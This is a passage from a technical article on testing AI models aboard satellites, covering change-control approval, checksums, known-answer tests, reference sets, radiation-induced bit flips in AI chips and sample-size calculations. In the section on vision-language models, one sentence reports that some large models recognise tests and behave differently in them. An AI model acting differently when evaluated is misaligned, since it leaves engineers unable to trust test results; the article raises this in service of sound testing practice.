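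These rules are not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its separate concept paper to cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and more advanced automation.

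The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a change to a medical device before the manufacturer makes it. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

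Spacecraft teams could borrow this approach, because a satellite that trains between contacts cannot wait for a committee to examine each new set of weights. The committee can approve the permitted changes, the test and the pass mark in advance, and the satellite can then check each new set against them. But this safeguard depends on how well the test detects faults, and a hospital can usually stop using a faulty device more easily than an operator can rescue a tumbling satellite.

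### Should the model stay frozen?

The main argument for freezing a model is that it preserves the evidence from testing. A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its known answers remain valid for the whole mission, and a checksum can confirm that the weights in orbit are the ones engineers tested. Each retraining makes the earlier test results less reliable as evidence about the model in service. The PASSIONS researchers warn that retraining can substantially alter a system's behaviour.

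Freezing the weights does not keep performance constant, and it would have left the false alarms of Φsat-2's anomaly software in place. ECSS objected to training in orbit partly because suitable computers were lacking, but since the Edge Node Lite flight that is no longer a general obstacle. ECSS also objected to the risk of a self-reinforcing loop, which better processors will not remove.

Supporters of adaptation can point out that a model is least adapted to its new camera on launch day, and that a narrow radio link makes retraining on Earth slow. The usual reply is to retrain on the ground and send only the weights that changed. A last layer of 1,000 weights at 16 bits each is 2 kilobytes, which would fit easily into one day's uplink even on SpIRIT.

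This answers only half of the objection, because the ground team also needs pictures to train on, and a downlink as slow as SpIRIT's can deliver very few. The satellite already has the pictures but lacks trusted labels, which are small enough to send up. On-board training therefore makes most sense where the downlink is the bottleneck, people on Earth can still provide reliable labels, and a bad update would lose only some pictures. A cloud filter can meet all three conditions.

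An attitude controller has less trouble getting labels, since its sensors measure the result of every command. It may also need to adapt more urgently, because a failed wheel or engine can make the original controller wrong at once. But the measuring equipment can also be faulty, as Hitomi's false estimate of its rotation shows, and a controller that learns by trial and error makes its errors with the real spacecraft. If a conventional safe mode can keep the spacecraft alive, engineers have time to build and test a replacement on the ground, as the Deep Space 1 team did over several months. A lander that loses an engine during descent doesn't have that time, so its designers would do better to train one fixed controller on many simulated failures before launch.

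## Choosing tests that fit on board

Once the team has decided what may change and how well the model must perform, it needs tests that fit the storage, power and time a small spacecraft can spare. Tests that use the least of these resources, such as checking the cloud filter's file for damage, should run first, because measuring the filter's accuracy is of little use if the file is damaged.

### File integrity

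The first layer compares every stored file with a checksum recorded when the file was last known to be good. It should cover the weights, the decision threshold, and the camera's scale factors. It should also cover the test pictures and their expected answers, because a damaged test picture can make a working model fail the test.

Damage to files that no program opens can go unnoticed for months. Edge Node Lite used ZFS, a file system that normally verifies a file only when something reads it. Lupu and colleagues therefore ran a scrub, which checks every file on the disk, six and twelve months after launch. Neither scrub found an error. ZFS also kept two copies of critical operating-system files, so it could have repaired some damage.

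A pass means the files have not changed since they were stored. They may still be the wrong files, as on Hitomi, and the processor may still make mistakes when it uses them.

### Known-answer tests

The next layer is a small set of known-answer tests. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025) describes what was in effect such a test on the International Space Station. A power fault had disabled the camera on the team's payload, IMAGIN-e, so they uploaded stored scenes and ran cloud and flood detection on those. The scores matched the ground results exactly, and the underlying outputs differed only by tiny rounding errors.

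Because of those rounding errors, the test needs a tolerance, and its expected answers should come from the same type of chip that flies. For another satellite, Kanyini, the same team had to convert the model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Its accuracy on 792 test pictures went from 97.22% to 97.10%, a net change of one picture. A test that required the workstation's answer for that picture would have reported a fault in a healthy computer. Two ground systems with Kanyini's type of chip gave indistinguishable results, so engineers can compute the expected answers on Earth with a close enough copy of the hardware.

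The test should compare the raw probability, because a fault that moves it from 0.83 to 0.55 leaves the label "cloudy" unchanged.

Running a handful of pictures through a processor tests only part of it. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) measures this for a simulated chip design that runs four test inputs through its calculating units whenever it loads a new block of weights. After the first layer of one network, the tests had covered only 88.7% of the possible hardware faults. A correct result still makes it very likely that the chip works for the weights it currently holds. New weights may expose a fault that the old ones did not, so an update calls for a new test even if the hardware passed the last one. Edge Node Lite flew without a deliberate test of its graphics processor's calculations, although Lupu and colleagues saw no sign of errors.

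As with a built-in hardware test, a badly trained filter can still pass.

### The labelled reference set

The reference set measures whether the model's answers are right, and its pictures should come from the satellite's own camera. Du and colleagues' cloud-detection model, first trained on Sentinel-2 pictures, classified only 40% of Kanyini's much coarser pictures correctly. After they retrained the model's final part on real Kanyini pictures, it classified 97% correctly. Flood detection, by contrast, worked slightly better on the new camera than on the old one. A set of converted Sentinel-2 pictures is therefore a stopgap, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

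Choosing pictures at random wastes space on easy cases. If clear snow makes up 2% of what the camera sees, a random set of 400 pictures will contain about eight pictures of it. A better set has a quota for each combination of conditions the satellite will meet (surface, season, height of the Sun, type of cloud), with extra places for rare scenes where a mistake would be serious. Lupu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they picked 40 of their many Moon images to cover different phases and overexposed frames.

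With quotas, the plain average no longer estimates everyday accuracy. Suppose snow makes up a quarter of the test set but only 2% of real pictures, and the filter gets 60% of the snow pictures and 96% of the others right. The plain average is 87%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 96, or about 95%. The team uses the weighted figure to measure the filter's overall value and compares the 60% with its minimum score for snow.

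Labelling pictures takes people's time, so it would help to know which ones to label first. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes DeepGini, a method that prioritises pictures for which the model gives each class a nearly equal probability. The model has to process all the pictures before DeepGini can rank them. DeepGini also ranks confident mistakes low. If a filter gave clear snow a 99% chance of being cloud, those pictures would go to the bottom of the list.

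Picking the most uncertain images can also yield many near-copies of one scene. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to select images that are informative as a group. In tests on simulated images of a satellite with changing backgrounds and faulty pixels, retraining with half the images labelled worked about as well as retraining with all of them labelled. The method was meant for choosing training data, though. A test set also has to catch errors that nobody suspects, so some of its images should be drawn at random.

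Storing the test set in a separate folder isn't enough to keep it out of training. Du and colleagues cut each large Kanyini image into 88 tiles, then assigned whole images to either training or testing. If they had shuffled the tiles, parts of the same bank of cloud could have ended up in both sets, and the score would have been too high. Splitting by whole image reduces variety, however, since the 792 test tiles come from only nine large images. Separating pictures by time alone doesn't work well, because a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit, like Edge Node Lite, passes over each place at nearly the same local time, and pictures taken weeks apart can be almost identical. The safest course is to reserve whole regions for testing and deny the training program read access to images of them.

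A reference set also becomes less reliable the more often engineers use it to choose between candidates. If they test twenty candidates and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, even though no candidate trained on the set. A second set, kept on Earth and used only before final approval, gives a less biased estimate of the chosen candidate's performance.

### When the camera ages

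As the camera ages, its new pictures look less like the stored ones. Banerjee and colleagues list lens flare, faulty pixels and sensor degradation among the causes of such distribution shift. A filter could therefore keep scoring 95% on the clean stored pictures while failing on new ones.

Edge Node Lite's thermal images had streaks, which its team attributes to the Sun crossing the frame as the spacecraft turned. The team reduced the streaks modestly by making the camera correct itself more often. In each correction, a shutter closes, the camera records its own noise, and the software subtracts that noise from later images. Saving one of these closed-shutter frames every month would take few resources and help engineers track how the sensor is ageing.

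One reasonable routine is to keep a fixed core of the reference set and replace a tenth of the set every few months. If the score on the core holds steady while the score on new pictures falls, the camera or the scenery has probably changed. If the core score falls too, the cause is more likely the model or the computer, because the core pictures haven't changed.

### Fresh pictures of known targets

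Some targets come with trusted labels. Star catalogues give positions and brightnesses, so a picture of a star field can reveal blur, dead pixels or a shifted lens. The Moon's position is just as predictable, and Edge Node Lite used its model to find the Moon in live images and turn towards it. The model drew the Moon's edge imprecisely, so the estimated centre wandered, and a similar test would need to allow for this. Predicting where the Moon should appear in the frame also depends on the spacecraft's orientation, so a mismatch may come from the star tracker.

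Pictures of the Moon can't show whether a filter distinguishes cloud from snow. To test that, the team could use surveyed sites on the ground, such as a salt flat, a lake with a stable shoreline, or an ice sheet with a weather station that records cloud. If the station reports a clear sky and the filter rejects the picture, the filter has probably mistaken snow for cloud. The test works only if the satellite keeps every picture of these sites, including those the filter rejects, because deleting them would hide the mistake. A few sites can't represent the whole planet, so these pictures supplement the reference set.

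### Relations that need no labels

Most new pictures have no labels. Metamorphic testing can still make some use of them by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a program whose output should double when its input doubles. If the output doesn't double, something is wrong, and the test can show this without anyone knowing the correct output for either input.

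To test a cloud filter, the software can cut two overlapping windows from one picture, the second shifted five pixels to the right. Both should normally get the same label. In a window 512 pixels wide, the shift replaces just under 1% of the area, so the true cloud cover can change by at most about one percentage point. With CloudScout's 70% limit, the label can correctly change only if the windows are roughly 69% to 71% cloud. If it often changes outside that range, the filter is reacting to something other than cloud. For a Moon tracker, shifting the image by 20 pixels should move the estimated centre by 20 pixels.

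*Software Testing for Machine Learning* warns that writing such rules is laborious when the inputs vary widely, but a cloud filter needs only a few. The main weakness is that these tests check only for consistency, so a filter that calls every picture cloudy would pass the shift test.

### Closed-loop scenarios

Stored pictures are a poor test of an attitude controller because its commands affect its next inputs. Hobbs and colleagues criticise the common practice of replaying recorded data for this reason. In their processor tests, a simulator responded to each command. These tests also showed that the controller issued commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between turns.

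Edge Node Lite had a related problem in orbit. Someone had inadvertently set the control gain to 2, so when the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the software commanded a 20-pixel turn. In the simplified controller with gain *g*, a value of exactly 2 makes every overshoot as large as the original error, so the pointing swings from side to side indefinitely. The software was also using images that were several frames old. Tracking became stable after the team lowered the gain to 0.5 and shortened the delay, among other changes. Testing whether the model could find the Moon in stored images would not have revealed either fault.

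During an onboard check, the controller could send its commands to a small simulation while conventional software kept control of the real wheels. The simulation may not need much detail, because Hobbs and colleagues found that textbook equations of motion came close to the flight results once they entered the actual starting conditions. They could not know those conditions exactly before the flight, so they valued ground tests for trends and expected limits. An onboard test can use fixed starting conditions, so its pass mark can be specific. For example, the controller might have to reach the target within two minutes and keep the camera at least 45 degrees from the Sun, the limit Hobbs and colleagues used.

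Passing a test shows only that the controller works under the simulated conditions. If friction in a wheel has doubled since launch and the simulation still uses the old value, the controller may pass and then miss its real target. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet included faulty sensors or wheels in their hardware tests, and an ageing spacecraft needs test scenarios with both.

### The Edge Node Lite brown-out

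Every self-check also loads the power supply and heats the computer. Early in development, the Edge Node Lite team tested power and temperature by making the graphics processor multiply matrices in an endless loop. They assumed this resembled training a neural network, which consists largely of such multiplications. This test revealed no problems. When they later ran the real training program on an engineering model, a ground copy of the flight hardware, the computer abruptly lost power after about 30 seconds.

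The loop had used more power on average than training did, but training drew very short spikes of current that exceeded what the spacecraft's supply could deliver. The voltage fell below the 12 volts the computer needed (a brown-out). The team fixed this by switching the computer from its 20-watt mode to its 15-watt mode, which changes the clock speeds of the processors and memory.

The test load has to resemble real use in both its peaks and its average, and the surest way to do that is to run the real program. A self-check that only classifies stored pictures doesn't show that the satellite can power a training session. Changing the power mode also changes how long each calculation takes, so the team has to remeasure the timing.

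Even the real program can behave differently in orbit. On IMAGIN-e, Du and colleagues' model heated the computer almost to its temperature limit and triggered automatic shutdowns they had never seen in the laboratory. They suspect that the flight unit's surroundings and protection thresholds were different. After they reduced the number of active processor cores, every run finished. Ground tests can also give misleading power figures. For the same cloud-detection job, Kanyini's emulator peaked at 5.8 watts and its engineering model at 7.3 watts.

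Heat can end a session quickly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on two satellites (*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, 2026). On one, the payload warmed from 45°C to 55°C in 48 seconds, and the satellite cut the payload's power. The first check in orbit should therefore be short and record temperature and current throughout.

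### A budget for an imaginary mission

Suppose a satellite's cloud filter works on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels in four colour bands, with 16 bits (2 bytes) per value. One picture takes up 512 × 512 × 4 × 2 bytes, or about 2.1 megabytes. The mission allows 1 gigabyte of storage for self-checks and ten minutes of computing for each check, and the filter needs 1.5 seconds per picture.

A reference set of 400 pictures fits in storage, but running all of it would use up the ten minutes. The team therefore runs the 100 pictures of rare scenes where mistakes are serious every time, plus a different third of the other 300, so that three checks cover the whole set.

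| Layer | Stored data | Work in each check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Checksums, a few kilobytes | Read about 950 megabytes at 50 megabytes a second | 19 seconds |
| Known answers | 10 pictures, 21 megabytes | Run all 10 at the start and again at the end | 30 seconds |
| Reference set | 400 pictures, 839 megabytes | Run 200 | 300 seconds |
| Relations | 40 recent pictures, 85 megabytes | Run each in two positions | 120 seconds |
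| Total | About 945 megabytes | | 469 seconds |

The known-answer tests run twice because some faults may appear only when the processor is hot. The total is just under eight minutes, which leaves about two minutes for loading files and repeating a doubtful result. At an average of 7 watts, the check uses 0.9 watt-hours. A controller would also need closed-loop scenarios, and the team would have to drop some pictures to make room for them.

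The computer could still get too hot to run the whole check at once. If it warmed as fast as the one in Huang and colleagues' test, it would have to split the check into at least ten sessions, with time to cool between them. The software should save each result immediately and report an interrupted check as incomplete.

Sending one test picture to the satellite at SpIRIT's uplink rate would take three weeks, so the satellite has to launch with its first set and later choose replacements from its own photographs. People on Earth then send up only the labels, but they have to see the pictures first. A colour thumbnail of 128 by 128 pixels takes 49 kilobytes, and forty of them would need about two days of SpIRIT's entire downlink. A thumbnail may not be clear enough to show thin cloud over snow, and the full picture would take another two days.

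### Models that answer in text

Vision-language models can go through the same layers, but with far fewer pictures. In Huang and colleagues' flights, a typical three-minute session processed eight frames, or about one every 22 seconds. At that speed, the 200 reference pictures would take 75 minutes. *OmniEarth* (2026) provides 9,295 images and 44,210 manually verified instructions that could serve as test items. Running every image once would take about 58 hours, so a team could fly only a small selection, and would still need pictures from its own camera.

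Operators can give such a model a new task without changing its weights. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (Welsh, Putane and colleagues, 2026) used written prompts to make a model look for new spacecraft parts. The model could handle large structures but had trouble locating small ones. Because a prompt can change the model's performance, the file check should cover it, and a new prompt needs its own labelled examples.

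Comparing text letter by letter would fail correct answers that are worded differently, so it is easier to grade fixed fields, such as the number of ships and their positions. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes a system that already separates fields from text, passing structured detections to software and, on request, a short description to the operator. The satellite can score the fields itself. It can send the description, which is tiny compared with a picture, to Earth for someone to check against the fields.

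One good answer is weak evidence, because many language models choose their words partly at random. *LLMSat* (2024) ran a language-model agent through the same simulated mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus five times. In one run the agent measured temperature above the permitted altitude, in another the spacecraft escaped the moon's gravitational influence, and in a third the agent succeeded. The team should ask each question several times and record the worst answer as well as the success rate. For known-answer tests, the team can turn off random word choice and compare the model's numerical scores for the first few words with the expected scores.

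Rewording a question provides another test that needs no labels, since asking about "ships" or "vessels" should produce the same count. Some large models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so test questions should look like ordinary requests.

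## Checking memory and processors for radiation faults

Radiation can corrupt a spacecraft's data or calculations without leaving an obvious trace. File checksums and known-answer tests help detect these faults. How much each test detects depends on where the radiation particle hits.

### Flipped bits, wrong results and interruptions

A charged particle passing through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. In a memory cell, this charge can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In a circuit doing a calculation, it can cause a brief false signal that ends up in the result. Either fault may lead to silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error message. A particle that upsets a device's control circuits can cause a functional interrupt, in which the device stops responding until someone restarts it or cuts its power. Occasionally a particle destroys the device.

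The rate of bit flips depends heavily on the orbit. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, cites an estimate for low Earth orbit of about one flip a day for every 2 billion bits. At that rate, a model of CloudScout's maximum size, 5 megabytes or 40 million bits, would have about one flip every 50 days. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, bits in one commercial type of memory flip about nine times as often, so the same model would have one every five or six days. An extreme solar event there can briefly raise the rate to one bit in a hundred per day. If that rate lasted a whole day, 400,000 of the model's bits would flip.

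### Why the position of the bit matters

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits store a whole number *e*, and the fraction bits give a factor between 1 and 2, which the computer multiplies by 2^(*e* − 127). For a weight of 0.5, the factor is 1 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes *e* to 254, or 11111110, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The same flip in the 16-bit format changes 0.5 to 32,768.

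Most weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is always 0, so flipping that bit nearly always makes a weight enormous. One such weight can outweigh everything else in the calculation and make the model give the same answer for every picture. In CloudScout's 16-bit format, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so at one flip every 50 days, radiation would flip a top exponent bit about every 800 days.

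An 8-bit whole number can take only 256 values, usually from −128 to 127, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps. If one step stands for 0.004, a flip might change a weight from 64 steps (0.256) to −64 steps (−0.256), which is wrong but no larger than the network's ordinary weights. *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices* (Porsia, Perlo and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that networks with 8-bit weights withstand random flips better than those with 32-bit weights.

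The protection covers only the weights. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulates an 8-bit accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks. The accelerator adds constants in each layer that are 32-bit whole numbers, and a bit flip can change one of them by more than 2 billion. The step size is often a 32-bit floating-point number shared by many weights, so damage to it changes all of those weights at once.

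Engineers can find a chip's sensitive bits by injecting faults in a simulation. The same study first runs each picture without a fault and saves the result. It then reruns the picture many times, each time flipping one random bit in the chip's registers (small stores that hold values during a calculation) at a random moment, and compares each result with the saved one.

### Beam tests of three AI chips

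Simulation covers only the faults that engineers choose to model, so they also test real hardware in a particle beam. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated a small Linux computer with protons. Its accelerator ran on an FPGA, a chip whose stored bits determine how its circuits connect, so a flipped bit can change the circuit. The neural network repeatedly classified ten test pictures in blocks of 100, and the computer reloaded the accelerator and the model between blocks.

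In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The program kept answering every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 10 megabytes, 0.5% of the board's memory. A second block contained three wrong answers.

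Seven other faults stopped the work. Two needed only a program restart, four needed a reboot or a board reset, and for the last the team switched off both the beam and the power. The count of silent errors may be too low, because the team had answers from only 62 of the 92 blocks it started.

Memon and colleagues could not determine why the network got stuck on "bird". A damaged constant in the last layer would explain it, because a huge constant for "bird" would outweigh anything in the picture. A stuck circuit could also explain it. The scheduled reload ended the observation after 39 wrong answers. The next block failed to finish, so the fault may have survived the reload.

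Google tested a much larger chip, its Trillium data-centre accelerator, for use on satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, report about one silent error per 17 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose). They expect a well-shielded satellite in their chosen low orbit to receive about 150 rad a year. At that dose, each chip would make about nine silent errors a year, or roughly one per 3 million inferences if it ran one inference per second. The chip itself caused a system crash about once per 5,000 rad, so there were about 300 silent errors for every such crash.

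Google considers this error rate probably acceptable for inference but says the effect on training needs more study. The AI workload stopped at the first significant error, so the test can't show whether a fault like Memon's would also have affected later answers.

In *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, a NASA team (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2025) ran an image classifier and an object detector on the chip, giving each the same picture repeatedly. Without radiation, the scores never changed. In the heavy-ion beam, most wrong scores lasted for a single inference, probably because the chip fetched a clean copy of the model from separate memory before the next one. Other errors persisted until the team restarted the whole system. In the worst cases, the object detector missed everything in the picture and reported nonexistent objects in the corners.

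Most of NASA's runs ended in a functional interrupt. The team predicts 0.8 to 0.9 interrupts in seven years for an orbit 800 kilometres up, and about 0.75 in five years for geostationary orbit. It advises checking that the chip still works at least weekly in the 800-kilometre orbit and daily in geostationary orbit.

The NASA beam covered little more than the chip, so it did not reach the memory that supplied clean copies of the weights. In orbit, radiation would hit that memory too, and a damaged weight there would be reloaded with every inference. A smaller proportion of errors could therefore clear by themselves in flight.

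### Which defence catches which fault

| Fault | Error-correcting memory | Checksum or scrub | Repeated calculation | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in a weight in memory | Corrects it | Detects it | Misses it, because both runs use the same weight | Detects it if it changes a test result |
| A single wrong calculation | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it only if it happens during the test |
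| A permanently faulty arithmetic unit | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the second run uses different hardware | Detects it if the test inputs expose the fault |

#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each group of data bits, commonly 8 for every 64. When the processor reads a group, the hardware checks the data against the extra bits and can correct one flipped bit or detect two. According to *Safe-NEureka*, a single particle more often flips several bits at once as transistors shrink, and that can be more than the code can correct. The memory on Google's accelerator had one uncorrectable error for about every 44 rad of radiation, which would mean three or four a year in orbit. Google's team also found wrong data when the memory had reported no uncorrectable error, and attributed this to the chip's logic and on-chip memory.

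A corrected error may still be present in memory. On Memon's board, Linux reported a corrected error at the same on-chip address in nine blocks. The hardware returned the right value each time but did not rewrite the stored one, so a single bit flip could have triggered all the reports. The reports continued after a reboot, which should have rewritten that part of memory, so the cell may have been faulty or hit by radiation more than once.

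The board's main memory had no error correction. All nine faults, which included both silent errors and interruptions, occurred when the beam was wide enough to cover the main memory as well as the processor. This is consistent with the memory having caused the faults but doesn't prove it, because all the wide-beam runs came after the narrow-beam ones, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

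#### Checksums on the copy in use

When the computer starts the cloud filter, it loads the weights from the drive into working memory. A bit flip there leaves the file on the drive intact, so a checksum of the file still passes while the filter gives wrong answers. The self-check should therefore also calculate a checksum of the weights where the accelerator reads them. Memon and colleagues suggest doing this before each reload, but they have not tested it.

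Checksums work badly for data that are supposed to change. During onboard training, the software changes the weights at every step and can calculate a final checksum only at the end. If radiation damages a weight before then, the software will calculate the checksum from the damaged data, and every later file check will pass. Checksums also can't detect a faulty arithmetic unit.

#### Scrubbing

A computer can scrub its memory as well as its drive, repairing errors at regular intervals before they accumulate. At the low-orbit rate from *Safe-NEureka*, a satellite with 1 gigabyte of error-correcting memory, in groups of 64 data bits, would get about four bit flips a day. Over a year without scrubbing, it would have just under a 1% chance of two separate flips landing in the same group, which the code could not correct. Daily scrubbing would reduce this chance to about 1 in 40,000. The satellite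 would need to scrub far more often in a solar storm. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends adjusting the scrubbing rate to the risk in each part of the orbit and to the faults the satellite measures.

An FPGA needs its own kind of scrubbing for the bits that define its circuits. Memon and colleagues point out that this scrubbing does not cover the data in the FPGA's memory blocks, the processor's registers or the main memory. "Scrubbing enabled" in a design document therefore means little unless the document specifies which memory is scrubbed.

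Lupu and colleagues suggest three reasons why the two scrubs of Edge Node Lite's drive were clean: the drive tolerates radiation well, the orbit is fairly mild at about 500 kilometres up, and the payload was usually switched off. The drive recorded only about 45 hours of operation in the year.

The Aerospace Corporation, a partner in the mission, had chosen the drive after testing seven drives of four models in a proton beam in August 2022. A computer continually wrote alternating patterns of 0s and 1s to each drive, read them back and compared them. The Western Digital drives had a tenth as many functional interrupts as those from the two other makers, and one competing drive failed permanently. For the model that flew, the team predicted about 0.5 interrupts a year, each needing a power cycle, and about 0.05 destructive failures a year. That failure rate meant roughly a 10% chance of losing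 the drive within two years.

If those predictions apply to a drive that is always on, the chance of an interrupt during 45 hours of use would be about 1 in 400. The flight is therefore weak evidence of how the drive's electronics would perform in continuous use. It is stronger evidence of how the stored files would hold up, because they were exposed to radiation all year whether the drive was on or off.

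The beam test had gaps as well. The team noticed a few corrupted bytes when it wrote data in blocks of 1 gigabyte instead of 100. It did not fully test the effects of accumulated dose, and it couldn't measure the current well enough to rule out latch-up, a short circuit that a particle can trigger inside a chip. The scrubs also can't replace the missing test of the satellite's graphics processor.

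#### Repeating a calculation

The simplest way to catch a one-off miscalculation is to run the same input twice and compare the results. If they differ, a third run can usually show which is right. Running every input twice doubles the computing time and energy, so a filter that deletes cloudy images might recheck only the images it has marked for deletion. Both runs will give the same wrong answer if they use the same damaged weight or broken circuit.

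Matrix multiplication can be checked with less computation. Suppose a processor multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns add up to 62 and 72. The processor can also get these totals by adding up the columns of the first matrix, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that row by the second matrix. If a fault turns 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, which reveals the error. For 512 by 512 matrices, the check adds about 0.6% to the work.

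Checks that compare totals can miss errors that cancel each other out. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested checks of this type on Hopper, the Nvidia processor family that includes the chip Starcloud flew. Software flipped bits in the results while the processor was multiplying. A scheme called TR-ABFT detected all single-bit flips and all bursts of flips, in 20 trials of each, but detected none of the errors confined to one row in ten trials. The study's own method repaired 59 errors exactly and recalculated one result that it couldn't repair safely. The tests used deliberate faults on the ground, so the results apply to the chosen error patterns and not to the mixture that radiation would cause.

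#### Known-answer tests

Known-answer tests are the most direct way to find a lasting fault like the one that made the network answer "bird", because they check the whole path from picture to result. Memon and colleagues recommend them but did not try them. If the satellite ran one picture with a known answer after every 50 real ones, such a fault could corrupt at most about 50 answers before a test caught it.

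Comparing only labels would have missed more than 98% of the corrupted results in an earlier beam test, which Memon and colleagues summarise. Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran a picture classifier 5,985 times under neutron radiation. In 2,932 runs, the output numbers were wrong but the program did not crash. The label changed in only 46 of those runs.

Known-answer tests rarely catch one-off errors. At Google's rate of one silent error in 3 million inferences, a check with 20 known-answer runs would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of encountering such an error. The satellite has to catch these errors during its real work, by repeating important calculations or checking their totals.

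### Test pictures designed to expose hardware faults

A faulty circuit may never produce a visible error when it processes ordinary pictures. If a wire inside a multiplier is stuck at 0, the result is wrong only when the wire should have carried a 1. In *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) designed pictures to reveal such faults. They first worked out which of a graphics processor's multipliers handles each pixel. They then used test software to search for pixel values that would expose stuck wires when multiplied by the weights in the network's first layer, and assembled these values into pictures.

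Six such pictures detected about 95% of the possible stuck-wire faults in the multipliers. An older method could need more than 6,000 special test networks and up to 600 megabytes of storage. Ruospo and colleagues simulated the faults in an open-source multiplier, so coverage on a real graphics processor may differ.

Their method compares the first layer's full output with a stored copy, but many commercial chips don't let users read that output. Porsia and colleagues solved this for a small processor by adjusting the rest of the picture until the network rated every possible answer almost equally likely, so that a small arithmetic error shows in the final scores. A single 1-kilobyte picture detected 96% of the stuck-wire faults in the processor's multiplier, again in simulation. Badat (2025) also worked without access to a chip's internals, and built a neural network specifically to reveal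 radiation errors in the Myriad X vision processor (*Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*).

*One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) describes a test that needs only one input and about 12 kilobytes of memory, but it is for chips that calculate inside memristors, an unusual type of memory. Processors can also run self-test programs, which are short sequences of instructions that exercise their circuits. *A Compaction Method for STLs for GPU in-field test* reduced the size and running time of such programs by up to 98% with little loss of coverage, which would make them easier to fit into a ten-minute check.

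Stuck wires are permanent faults, but many of the radiation errors in the beam tests were temporary. The designed pictures are therefore most useful for finding lasting damage, and perhaps for checking an FPGA, where a flipped bit can act like a broken circuit until someone reloads the design.

Retraining can also make these pictures obsolete. Ruospo and colleagues' pictures depend on the first layer's weights, so they would remain valid on a satellite that retrains only the last layer, as SpIRIT did. Porsia and colleagues' picture works only if the final scores are almost tied, which retraining the last layer would probably change. The team would then have to design a new picture, or at least check in simulation how many faults the old one still detects.

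## Working out how many test cases are needed

The imaginary mission's cloud filter may reject at most 1% of clear pictures, and each check has time for 200 pictures from the reference set. Even if the filter gets all 200 right, that does not show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

### The zero-failure rule

If a filter wrongly rejects a fraction *p* of clear pictures, it has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of correctly accepting *n* independent clear pictures in a row. At an error rate of 1%, it would accept 100 in a row 37% of the time, so doing so is only weak evidence that its error rate is below 1%.

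The team first chooses α, the largest acceptable chance that a filter at the limit passes by luck. It then needs enough pictures to make (1 − *p*)^*n* no larger than α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

With α at 5% and *p* at 1%, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 clear pictures without an error. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers.

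Here, "95% confidence" means that a filter at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a filter that has passed is 95% likely to be good, because that probability also depends on how likely the filter was to be good before the test.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the same formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the decision threshold after the test, at a level where the software makes no errors on under-age faces, and acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. A cloud filter's threshold should therefore be fixed before the test.

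All 299 pictures must be clear, because the limit applies to clear pictures. Showing that the AI meets the mission's other requirement, 90% correct in every kind of scene, takes 29 pictures of each kind without an error. At 1.5 seconds per picture, 299 pictures take seven and a half minutes. A run of 2,995 would take 75 minutes and 6.3 gigabytes of storage, but the mission allows only 1 gigabyte.

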